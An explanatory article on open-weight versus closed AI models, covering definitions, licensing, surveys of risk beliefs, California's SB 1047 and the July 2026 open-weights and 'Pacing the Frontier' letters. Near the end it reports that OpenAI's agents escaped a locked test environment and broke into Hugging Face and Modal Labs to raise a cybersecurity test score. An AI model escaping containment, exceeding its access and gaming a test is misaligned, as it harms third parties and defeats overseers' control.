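# Open and closed AI models: how views on openness divide people who agree about AI risk

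## What do "open" and "closed" mean for an AI model?

An AI model is closed if its developer keeps it on its own servers and sells access to it, and open if the developer posts it online for anyone to download. Companies, researchers and governments have argued for years about which is better, and the argument has intensified as models have become able to write software, carry out long tasks unaided and find security holes. People who agree that advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree about whether models should be open, and they often side with people who don't share their view of the danger.

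The developer publishes or withholds a file of numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists essentially of billions or trillions of these adjustable values. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, an algorithm tunes the weights during training until the model can predict text and then write it, and the weights come to encode much of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

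An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Open-source AI is a narrower category than open weights, in which the developer releases enough code, information about the data and legal rights for others to use, study, modify and share the model. Politicians and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open weights. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained to Scientific American of "a lot of mixing up between the two".

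### What a download allows

Someone with the weights can run the model privately. They can pay for their own hardware and electricity, or choose among companies that will host it, as the Open Source Initiative points out in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). (The Initiative, or OSI, is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.) A customer of a closed model depends on one provider and sends it every prompt. But how much independence the weights give someone depends on the size of the model. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family from a university in Abu Dhabi, takes up 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). i-SCOOP reports that Moonshot recommends running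 it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. Running a model that large takes a small data centre or the money to rent one.

Researchers with the weights can also trace how an input moves through the model's layers, while an API customer sees little more than the output. But weights are hard to interpret, and they contain no usable record of the training data. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a model that the research institute Ai2 published with its full training data and checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Researchers added new information to the data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it, an experiment they could not have run with the finished weights alone.

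Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to add a skill or change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, while somebody else might do it to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the developer "prohibits, mediates, or oversees" any such change. Nobody oversees people who download a model in this way, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds the future of open weights particularly concerning.

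Finally, downloaded weights are permanent, whereas the developer of a closed model can alter or retire it at any time. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of whether AI models can stand in for Korean survey respondents, compared Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash with an open-weight model from LG. One point of the comparison was that a researcher can fix open weights and rerun them indefinitely, while a hosted commercial model can drift. But CSET notes that once a model is released, nobody, including its developer, can close it again or effectively contain it, so a flaw discovered later stays in every copy already downloaded.

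### The steps from closed to open

Developers have more than two options. The table lists them from most closed to most open, with an example model from late 2026 for each.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Moonshot's version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyber restrictions |
| Vetted access | Use of the model, for people the developer has approved | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its full cyber abilities |
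| Hosted access | An app or API for the general public | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Open weights | The weights, to download and change | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Open-source AI | Weights, code, an account of the data, and the right to use them all | K2-Horizon |

A single model can have several levels of access at once. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse and released the weights of that version to the public. It solves 81% of the problems on a hard cyber test, while the version without that restriction solves 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. OpenAI similarly offered its closed model GPT-6 Astra to ordinary subscribers but, as Axios reported in September 2026, limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

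An open model can perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. In early November, Moonshot put the K3.1 Pro weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The company claims the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). A developer's own benchmark figures deserve some skepticism, and in September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) still put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

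### Why most "open" models are not open source

The last row of the table is based on a formal standard, the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published as version 1.0 in October 2024. It carries over four freedoms from software: anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To allow this, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

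Developers can keep the raw data private where they cannot lawfully share it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the OSI allowed this so that open-source AI would be possible in fields such as medicine. Critics consider it a gap in the standard. Some argue that data is to AI what source code is to software, because the weights encode the data's statistical properties. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved.

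Even with that allowance, few well-known models meet the definition. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Volunteers had earlier tested the definition on existing models, and Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from Mistral all failed. Most of the models that passed, such as Pythia and OLMo, came from non-profit or research groups, though Google's T5 also passed.

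A model's licence can also stop it from counting as open. Under the terms of Kimi K3, which Willison reproduces, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Such a company has to ask permission, so K3 would fail the first freedom even if Moonshot published all its data. Moonshot doesn't claim otherwise, and uses the term "open weight" throughout its own materials. Other developers are less careful, and critics call it open-washing when a company markets a system as open while withholding the parts that outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse it. The label can also matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from certain duties.

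K2-Horizon is an example of a complete release. Its makers published six models, 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each stage, under licences that allow broad reuse. They follow a definition of openness from LLM360, the open-model project that the models belong to. The Open Source Initiative has not certified the models because it does not review individual systems.

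### Releasing a model and being able to build one

Arguments about openness often merge the question of whether a developer releases its models' weights with the question of how many organisations can develop frontier models (those near the best of their time). Many organisations could develop frontier models without any of them releasing the weights.

Whether AI models are open is a separate question from how many companies can build them. Anybody may download Kimi K3, for example, but very few organisations could have made it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, and the blog Interconnected describes Moonshot's wish for licence revenue as understandable given how expensive such a model is to train. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, publishes open-weight models and has more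 than $100 billion in commitments for its own data-centre and cloud capacity over five years. Nvidia expects to spend a growing share of that on training more of these models. If four companies like Nvidia trained every frontier model and published them all, the field would be entirely open but extremely concentrated. It would be much less concentrated if twenty rivals each trained one, even if they all kept their models closed.

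It is harder to say how few can afford it. SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on frontier models with a reported $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3. Figures like DeepSeek's would put frontier development within reach of a mid-sized university, but they probably leave out most of the cost, including experiments that a newcomer would also have to pay for. In *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) reported that chief executive Yang Zhilin said the $4.6 million figure for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was not official. Yang said the true cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

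Release does spread some power. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch, so many more organisations can adapt a frontier model than can build one. Other companies can also compete to host it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that with R1's weights public, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for running the model, and no single vendor could set the price. The effect on price varies, though. When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering it on one marketplace, most at the same price as Moonshot. Those who download a model also still have to wait for someone else to train the next generation. Smith and colleagues point out that scarce computing power concentrates influence in a few hands even when models are open.

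### Distillation

Outsiders can reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer sends the teacher many questions through an ordinary API and trains the student to produce similar answers. A developer with access to the teacher's weights can also see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carries more information than the single word it writes. In another variant, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. Much distillation is routine engineering inside one laboratory, and the K2-Horizon team used several teachers at once to finish its smallest model. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor. Developers of closed models commonly forbid this in their terms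 of use, and so does at least one open-weight developer. The terms for customers who use Moonshot's Kimi models through the data company Databricks call the models "proprietary" and forbid using their outputs to train or distil a competing system.

### The parties to the dispute

Five groups recur in the debate, and a person can belong to more than one. Risk-concerned people believe advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe, but the term doesn't imply any particular view on openness. Pause advocates want laws or agreements to halt or slow frontier development at all labs, open or closed. Accelerationists want faster AI development and think most proposed limits do more harm than good. Closed-lab safety proponents want safety-minded companies to build frontier models and keep the weights of the most capable ones private. Governments, including their legislatures and agencies, regulate,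 fund and buy AI.

### From OpenAI to Kimi K3

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. It held back the full version of GPT-2 for much of 2019, citing misuse. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, it sold access to its leading models without releasing their weights, though in 2025 it again released open weights, for less capable models. Meta helped to make open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed broad reuse, and drew the world's attention to China's open-weight developers. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Three days later it had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. On 27 July it released the weights, so that other companies could run the model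 on their own computers.

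## Do beliefs about AI risk predict views on open models?

Commentators on AI policy sometimes claim that knowing how much someone fears AI tells you little about whether they want open models. A survey could easily test this by asking a few thousand people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether developers should be free to release powerful models, then comparing each person's answers. No published survey appears to report that comparison. Voters in a 2023 American poll answered rough versions of both questions, but the announcement of the results gives only the totals for each question, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

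That evidence supports only the narrower claim that most of the organisations that have asked for restrictions on open models are concerned about AI risk. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who are concerned about AI risk want restrictions, and the correlation depends heavily on that number.

### A poll that asked voters both questions

In early September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates guardrails on AI. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it, and 30% did neither. In the same survey, 71% said that AI's potential risks exceed its benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution". The other 29% thought that too much caution would make people miss some of the benefits.

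These totals limit the possible correlation, though they aren't enough to calculate it. Between 25% and 66% of cautious voters opposed open-sourcing. The share would be highest if all the opponents, 47% of voters, belonged to the cautious 71%. Even then, about a third of cautious voters would not have opposed it. The share would be lowest if all of the 29% who worried about too much caution opposed it, because cautious voters would then account for only the remaining 18 points of opposition.

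Statisticians often summarise the link between two yes-or-no answers with phi, a correlation coefficient that is 0 when the answers are unrelated, 1 when they match perfectly and −1 when they are exact opposites. The poll's totals are consistent with a phi anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.60. That rules out a near-perfect match between caution and opposition to open models, but the two could still be unrelated or fairly strongly linked in either direction.

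The caution question is also a poor measure of whether someone is risk-concerned, since a voter who worries about jobs or fake videos could easily choose caution. Two months earlier, YouGov had asked a more direct question about AI risk in another poll for the same institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of the 1,001 voters in that poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The September poll sampled different voters, but if a similar share of them would have agreed, at least a third of that share didn't oppose open-sourcing either.

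The wording on openness was imprecise too. The AI Policy Institute says it didn't mention weights because most respondents wouldn't know the term, and many had probably never thought about the subject before YouGov asked. The poll also predates DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese open-weight models that followed it.

Newer polls have found broad support for controls on AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,690 American adults support federal authority to block a risky system. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Neither figure measures opposition to open weights. Officials could use a blocking power against closed models as well as open ones. An off switch is harder to reconcile with open weights, because nobody can switch off a copy on someone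 else's computer, but voters who want one may not have considered that.

### What researchers have asked the experts

The most direct survey of experts' views on releasing AI models is now more than three years old. In April and May 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and non-profits to respond to 50 statements, and 51 replied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One statement was that companies trying to build AGI should not release powerful models as open source "unless they can demonstrate" that this is safe enough. Of the 51 respondents, 43 (84%) agreed, 29 of them strongly. Seven disagreed and one took neither side.

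The "unless" makes it hard to tell whether this is a consensus for keeping powerful models closed. Someone who thinks developers have already shown their open models to be safe enough can agree with the statement, and so can someone who thinks no powerful model will ever pass the test. Schuett and colleagues call the statement "No open-sourcing" in their list, but elsewhere in the paper they relabelled it "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misconceptions. They also suspected that their statements on deployment got slightly less support than others because they were too general. The respondents' other answers suggest that many of them leaned towards closed models. For example, 45 of the 51 agreed that a company's information security should grow with the capabilities of its models until it rivals that of intelligence agencies, and there would be little reason to guard weights that closely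 if the company planned to post them online.

The survey can't show whether respondents' beliefs about risk predict their views on release, because none of its 50 statements measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The comparison would have been difficult anyway, since Schuett and colleagues chose people for their record in AGI safety and governance, and such a sample probably contains few people who dismiss the danger. The responses do hint that openness divides specialists more than most safety measures do. The statement on open-sourcing drew disagreement from 13.7% of respondents, the third-highest share of the 50, compared with an average of 4.6%. Only two people disagreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Views on open-sourcing differed little by employer. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement with the statement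 was 1.24 among company staff, 1.27 in civil society and 1.36 among academics, though the groups were small.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured beliefs about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI, none of which concerned openness. Of the participants, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

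Field did ask one question about policy, though, which was when people should build AGI. The options ran from never to as fast as possible, and the answers correlated strongly with beliefs about risk. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who would never build it gave 1.8. Tech Brew (2025) reported a similar pattern in a much larger University College London survey, where researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Experts' beliefs about AI evidently do predict some of their policy views, including how fast development should go, so if those beliefs predicted views on openness poorly, the reason would be specific to openness.

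The UCL survey is the largest of the expert surveys here and the one that most plays down catastrophic risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer, while 4.0% named alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what people want), 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few hands, and 3% named existential risk. The team then tested whether people's worries varied with their gender, employer, optimism, opinion of the public's understanding and belief that AGI is inevitable. They did not test whether worries varied with views on openness.

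The question is also a poor measure of how many researchers are concerned about risk. Someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The UCL team's own summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. An earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead and, according to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that approach because it treats AI researchers as if they had a special ability to forecast. They may be right, but anyone correlating risk beliefs with other views has to choose a measure, and here that choice changes the share of researchers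 counted as worried from 3% to roughly 40%.

Survey researchers have mostly studied other questions. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, for example, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mainly on AI's benefits and risks, whether it can be conscious or make art, and whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without consent.

### Who asked the US government for restrictions

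Another approach is to look at who wants restrictions. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, invited public comments on open-weight models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had submitted a comment himself, analysed all 332 in Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*.

Ball pasted all the comments, more than half a million words, into a single prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He also gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in novel-length portions. Both models estimated that roughly 80% of the comments were broadly in favour of open models. Ball did not check the results by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70%. A minority wanted to ban or severely restrict open models, and almost all the organisations in that minority were non-profits focused on AI safety. The supporters were much more varied,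 and included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

Ball does not say exactly how many commenters wanted restrictions. If 70% to 80% of the comments were favourable, between 66 and 100 were not, but some of those were ambiguous. Ball's favourable group also includes many commenters who thought developers should keep frontier models closed at first and open them, or similar ones, after a delay. Others supported openness with "appropriate safeguards", a phrase that Ball suspected let them avoid the trade-off. Ball thinks openness should be the default, and someone less friendly to open models might have put some of these comments in a middle category.

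The commenters were also self-selected. Writing to a federal agency takes time and some expertise, so the comments over-represent organisations with policy staff and people with strong feelings. Ball notes that technology companies were over-represented among the private-sector comments. People who worry about AI risk but have no firm opinion on open weights had little reason to write, and they may be far more typical than the non-profits that did. Still, if the two AI models read the comments roughly correctly, hardly anyone outside the AI safety community wrote to ask for restrictions in 2024.

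Even if nearly everyone who wants restrictions on open models belongs to the AI safety community, most people in that community may not want them. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for such restrictions in their comments to the government, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comments are weak evidence of what these leaders believe, because companies have commercial and political reasons for what they tell the government.

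### How the correlation can be weak when nearly all restrictors are worried

Suppose that 300 people in a hypothetical group of 1,000 are risk-concerned. Sixty of those 300 favour restricting open models, as do 7 of the other 700. About 90% of the people who favour restrictions are then risk-concerned, even though only 20% of risk-concerned people favour restrictions.

| Invented population | Favour restriction | Do not favour it | Total |
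|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-concerned | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not risk-concerned | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

There are 67 restrictors and 60 of them are risk-concerned, which is about 90%. Yet only 60 of the 300 risk-concerned people, or 20%, are restrictors. To calculate phi, multiply the two cells in which fear and restriction go together or are both absent (60 and 693), subtract the product of the other two cells (240 and 7), and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

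phi = (60 × 693 − 240 × 7) / √(300 × 700 × 67 × 933) = 39,900 / 114,575 ≈ 0.35

If 240 of the 300 risk-concerned people favoured restriction instead, along with 27 of the other 700, risk-concerned people would still make up about 90% of the restrictors (240 out of 267). But phi would be 0.79, a very strong correlation. Ball looked at the restrictors and found that they came almost entirely from the safety community, as he would have in either population. His count is therefore compatible with both a weak correlation and a strong one.

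A correlation of 0.35 isn't obviously weak, either. In the original population, 20% of risk-concerned people favour restriction, against 1% of everyone else, so the risk-concerned are twenty times as likely to favour it. Phi is low partly because few people favour restriction. With 300 risk-concerned people and 67 supporters of restriction, it could not exceed 0.41 even if every supporter were risk-concerned. In Field's network of experts' beliefs, a correlation of 0.25 was enough to connect two beliefs, so a real correlation of 0.35 would have appeared as a link.

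Still, concern about AI risk is a poor basis for guessing that someone wants restrictions on open models. In the original population, only one in five risk-concerned people want restrictions, although nine in ten people who want restrictions are concerned about risk. Anyone who calls the correlation between the two beliefs weak or strong should say which of these figures they mean.

The answer would also depend on what counts as a restriction. Schuett and colleagues found 84% support for a conditional rule among specialists, while fewer than a third of the NTIA commenters seem to have wanted anything like a ban. The gap is due partly to who responded and partly to how the restriction was worded, and nobody has asked a single group about both versions.

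### Research papers and open-model users

Research papers offer another indirect test. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination and injustice, while AI safety researchers pay more attention to what increasingly capable systems might do, including causing catastrophes. If beliefs about catastrophe determined people's views on openness, the two fields should write about openness differently. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used an AI model to score how each paper dealt with the other field. More than 95% barely engaged with it. Among the other 163 papers, 32 attacked the other field, 72 set its concerns beside their own without really discussing them, and 59 tried to combine the two.

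A second AI model then sorted the content of those 163 papers into 15 themes. Openness, and how to balance it against security, was the only theme that appeared significantly more often in some of the three groups than in others. No theme, including openness, appeared significantly more often in safety papers than in ethics papers. In this small collection, a paper's attitude to the other field was a better guide to whether it discussed openness than its own field was.

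Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that safety papers study open-weight models mainly as a misuse problem, while ethics papers focus more on accountability. Some papers that combine the two fields also examine who controls AI systems and who can afford to use them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the underlying dispute as one about how much centralised control over AI is justified, which is a political question as well as a technical one.

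This is weak evidence about people's beliefs. A paper counts towards the theme if it discusses openness at all, whichever side it takes. The AI model recorded whether papers endorsed or contested the ideas they discussed, but across all the themes it marked only 1.36% of instances as contesting anything, so we can learn little from its labels about who opposes whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the grouping of papers by hand, but not the coding of themes. With only 163 papers, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between the fields. A paper's field is also a poor indicator of what its author fears. Much of the safety collection is technical work on making models robust, which a researcher can do without expecting a catastrophe.

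There is a little evidence from people who have chosen open models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run such models themselves. It labels 14 remarks as seeing high risk and 14 as seeing low risk, which suggests that liking open models doesn't require dismissing the dangers of AI. But the remarks had little to do with extinction. The example given for high risk is a complaint that the "long-term relationships" companies sell with their AI products seem isolating, and the example for low risk is a comment that people would scam each other with or without a language model.

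## Who has sided with whom when rules were proposed?

Two disputes since 2024 have led companies, researchers and campaigners to take public positions that bear on open models. The first was over SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models that California's legislature passed in 2024. The second came in July 2026, when a group of companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights and, four days later, employees of some of those companies asked it to help build the means to slow AI down. Neither dispute divided people neatly by how much they feared AI.

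### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that training also had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations.

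Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, according to Inside Global Tech. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* also lists an annual review, a copy of the protocol for the state's attorney general, and a further assessment before release. None of these requirements prohibited open weights. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters wrote that a developer could open-source any covered model if it ran safety tests and reached a reasonable judgement about the results.

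Developers of open models still had reasons to worry, most obviously the shutdown duty, which they could not carry out on downloaded copies. But according to the Assembly's analysis, developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled themselves, and the open-source community's downloads would not contain a kill switch.

The duties on modified models were harder to explain away. A developer's protections had to be reasonably designed to prevent "unsafe modifications". The developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer, but the developer of an open model can't stop people who download the weights from fine-tuning them. The bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model unless the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That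 is 30% of the computing that made a model covered, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close. So the original developer would have had to consider what strangers might do to its model before releasing the weights.

Whether this was a flaw depends on what you think the law was for. If anyone can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, it makes sense to ask the developer how dangerous the model is without them. But a developer of open models would have been responsible for the actions of people it couldn't monitor or stop, and a cautious company might have kept its weights private.

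### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The bill's best-known supporters were publicly worried about catastrophe. In August 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in their *Letter to CA state leadership* that they were "deeply concerned" about severe risks from the next generation of AI, and they described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. Lessig supported the bill despite having promoted openness himself as a co-founder of Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely.

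The opponents had much less in common. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had argued the year before that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error, so his opposition to the bill did go with a low estimate of the danger. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, stressed the benefits of open models for science and security in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. A coalition whose letter NetChoice (2024) published described itself as from "across the ideological spectrum". It objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models when it should have regulated their misuse.

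Other critics shared the bill's aims. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible development but that the bill needed work to avoid harming the open-source community. After the legislature passed the bill on 29 August, Mozilla (2024) asked the governor to consider the serious harm it might do. In a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the writers welcomed late amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

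*Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill* (2024), an anonymous forum post, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the bill's opponents, and labour unions, Hollywood figures and current and former employees of AI companies among its supporters. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but if it is right about OpenAI and Google, the companies of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis opposed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, even though both men had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

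Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to closed models as much as open ones.

The fight over SB 1047 is a poor measure of views on openness. The bill imposed the same duties on closed models, so a company could oppose it without caring about open weights. Someone could also support it and be happy for developers to publish any model that passed the tests. In opposing the bill, people who wanted to protect open models worked alongside both people who thought the danger from AI was imaginary and people who thought it was real.

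### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and US officials responded before anyone outside the company could download it. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, wrote in its newsletter *AISN #78* that the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

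On 23 July nearly 200 startups asked the White House not to crack down. The next day 25 companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with the same message. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral. Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, which had all criticised SB 1047, also signed. Nvidia's chief executive introduced the letter by writing that the world needs both closed and open frontier models (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026).

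OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter on the first day. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic never signed, though its chief executive wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's summary that day, *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft, which had steered the project, counted more than 270 a day later.

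Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, since someone can still break into it or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed models makes each one a single point of failure. Public weights, they say, let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and give defenders models comparable to those that attackers use.

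The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer can't control the weights after releasing them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories think the right response is to support defenders and base protections on demonstrated harms, without prohibiting open weights.

That concession weakens the comparison with open-source software, on which much of the safety case depends. When a volunteer finds a security flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can publish a fix, and most users want to install it. Researchers who find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but people who want that ability will keep the old one. The argument about undetected failures is stronger. In the same month, the public learned that a closed developer had lost control of its own agents for several days.

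The letter's signatories asked the government to avoid "premature" restrictions, but they didn't say when a restriction would stop being premature, and they didn't argue that every model should be open. Someone who thinks that today's open models are fine and that a much more capable one would be a disaster could have signed it without contradiction.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July, three days before the open-weights letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to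 adapt. Hugging Face and Modal, which OpenAI's closed models had attacked, both signed the open-weights letter.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't mention open weights.

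The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the request came only days after some of the same labs had championed openness. The two positions are compatible, at least for now. The open-weights letter is about who may have a finished model, while the employees' statement is about how fast companies build the next one. A person could want the leading labs to slow down and still want models that are a few months behind to be available for everyone to download. The positions would conflict if an open-weight model became good enough to automate AI research, because governments would then have to control the pace of research by everyone with a copy and enough chips to run it.

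### How organisations lined up in July 2026

The table combines Microsoft's list of signatories from 3 August with a copy of the employees' list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July, when the employees' list had 1,134 names. The two company endorsements are as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Organisation | Open-weights letter | Known support for *Pacing the Frontier* |
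|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed after launch | Company endorsement and 330 employees |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Company endorsement and 533 employees |
| Google | Signed after launch | 191 employees |
| Meta | Original signatory | 62 employees |
| Thinking Machines | Did not sign | At least six employees |
| Microsoft | Original signatory | At least one employee |
| Amazon | Signed after launch | At least one employee |
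| Mistral | Original signatory | At least one employee |
| EleutherAI | Signed after launch | At least one employee |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Signed after launch | None known |
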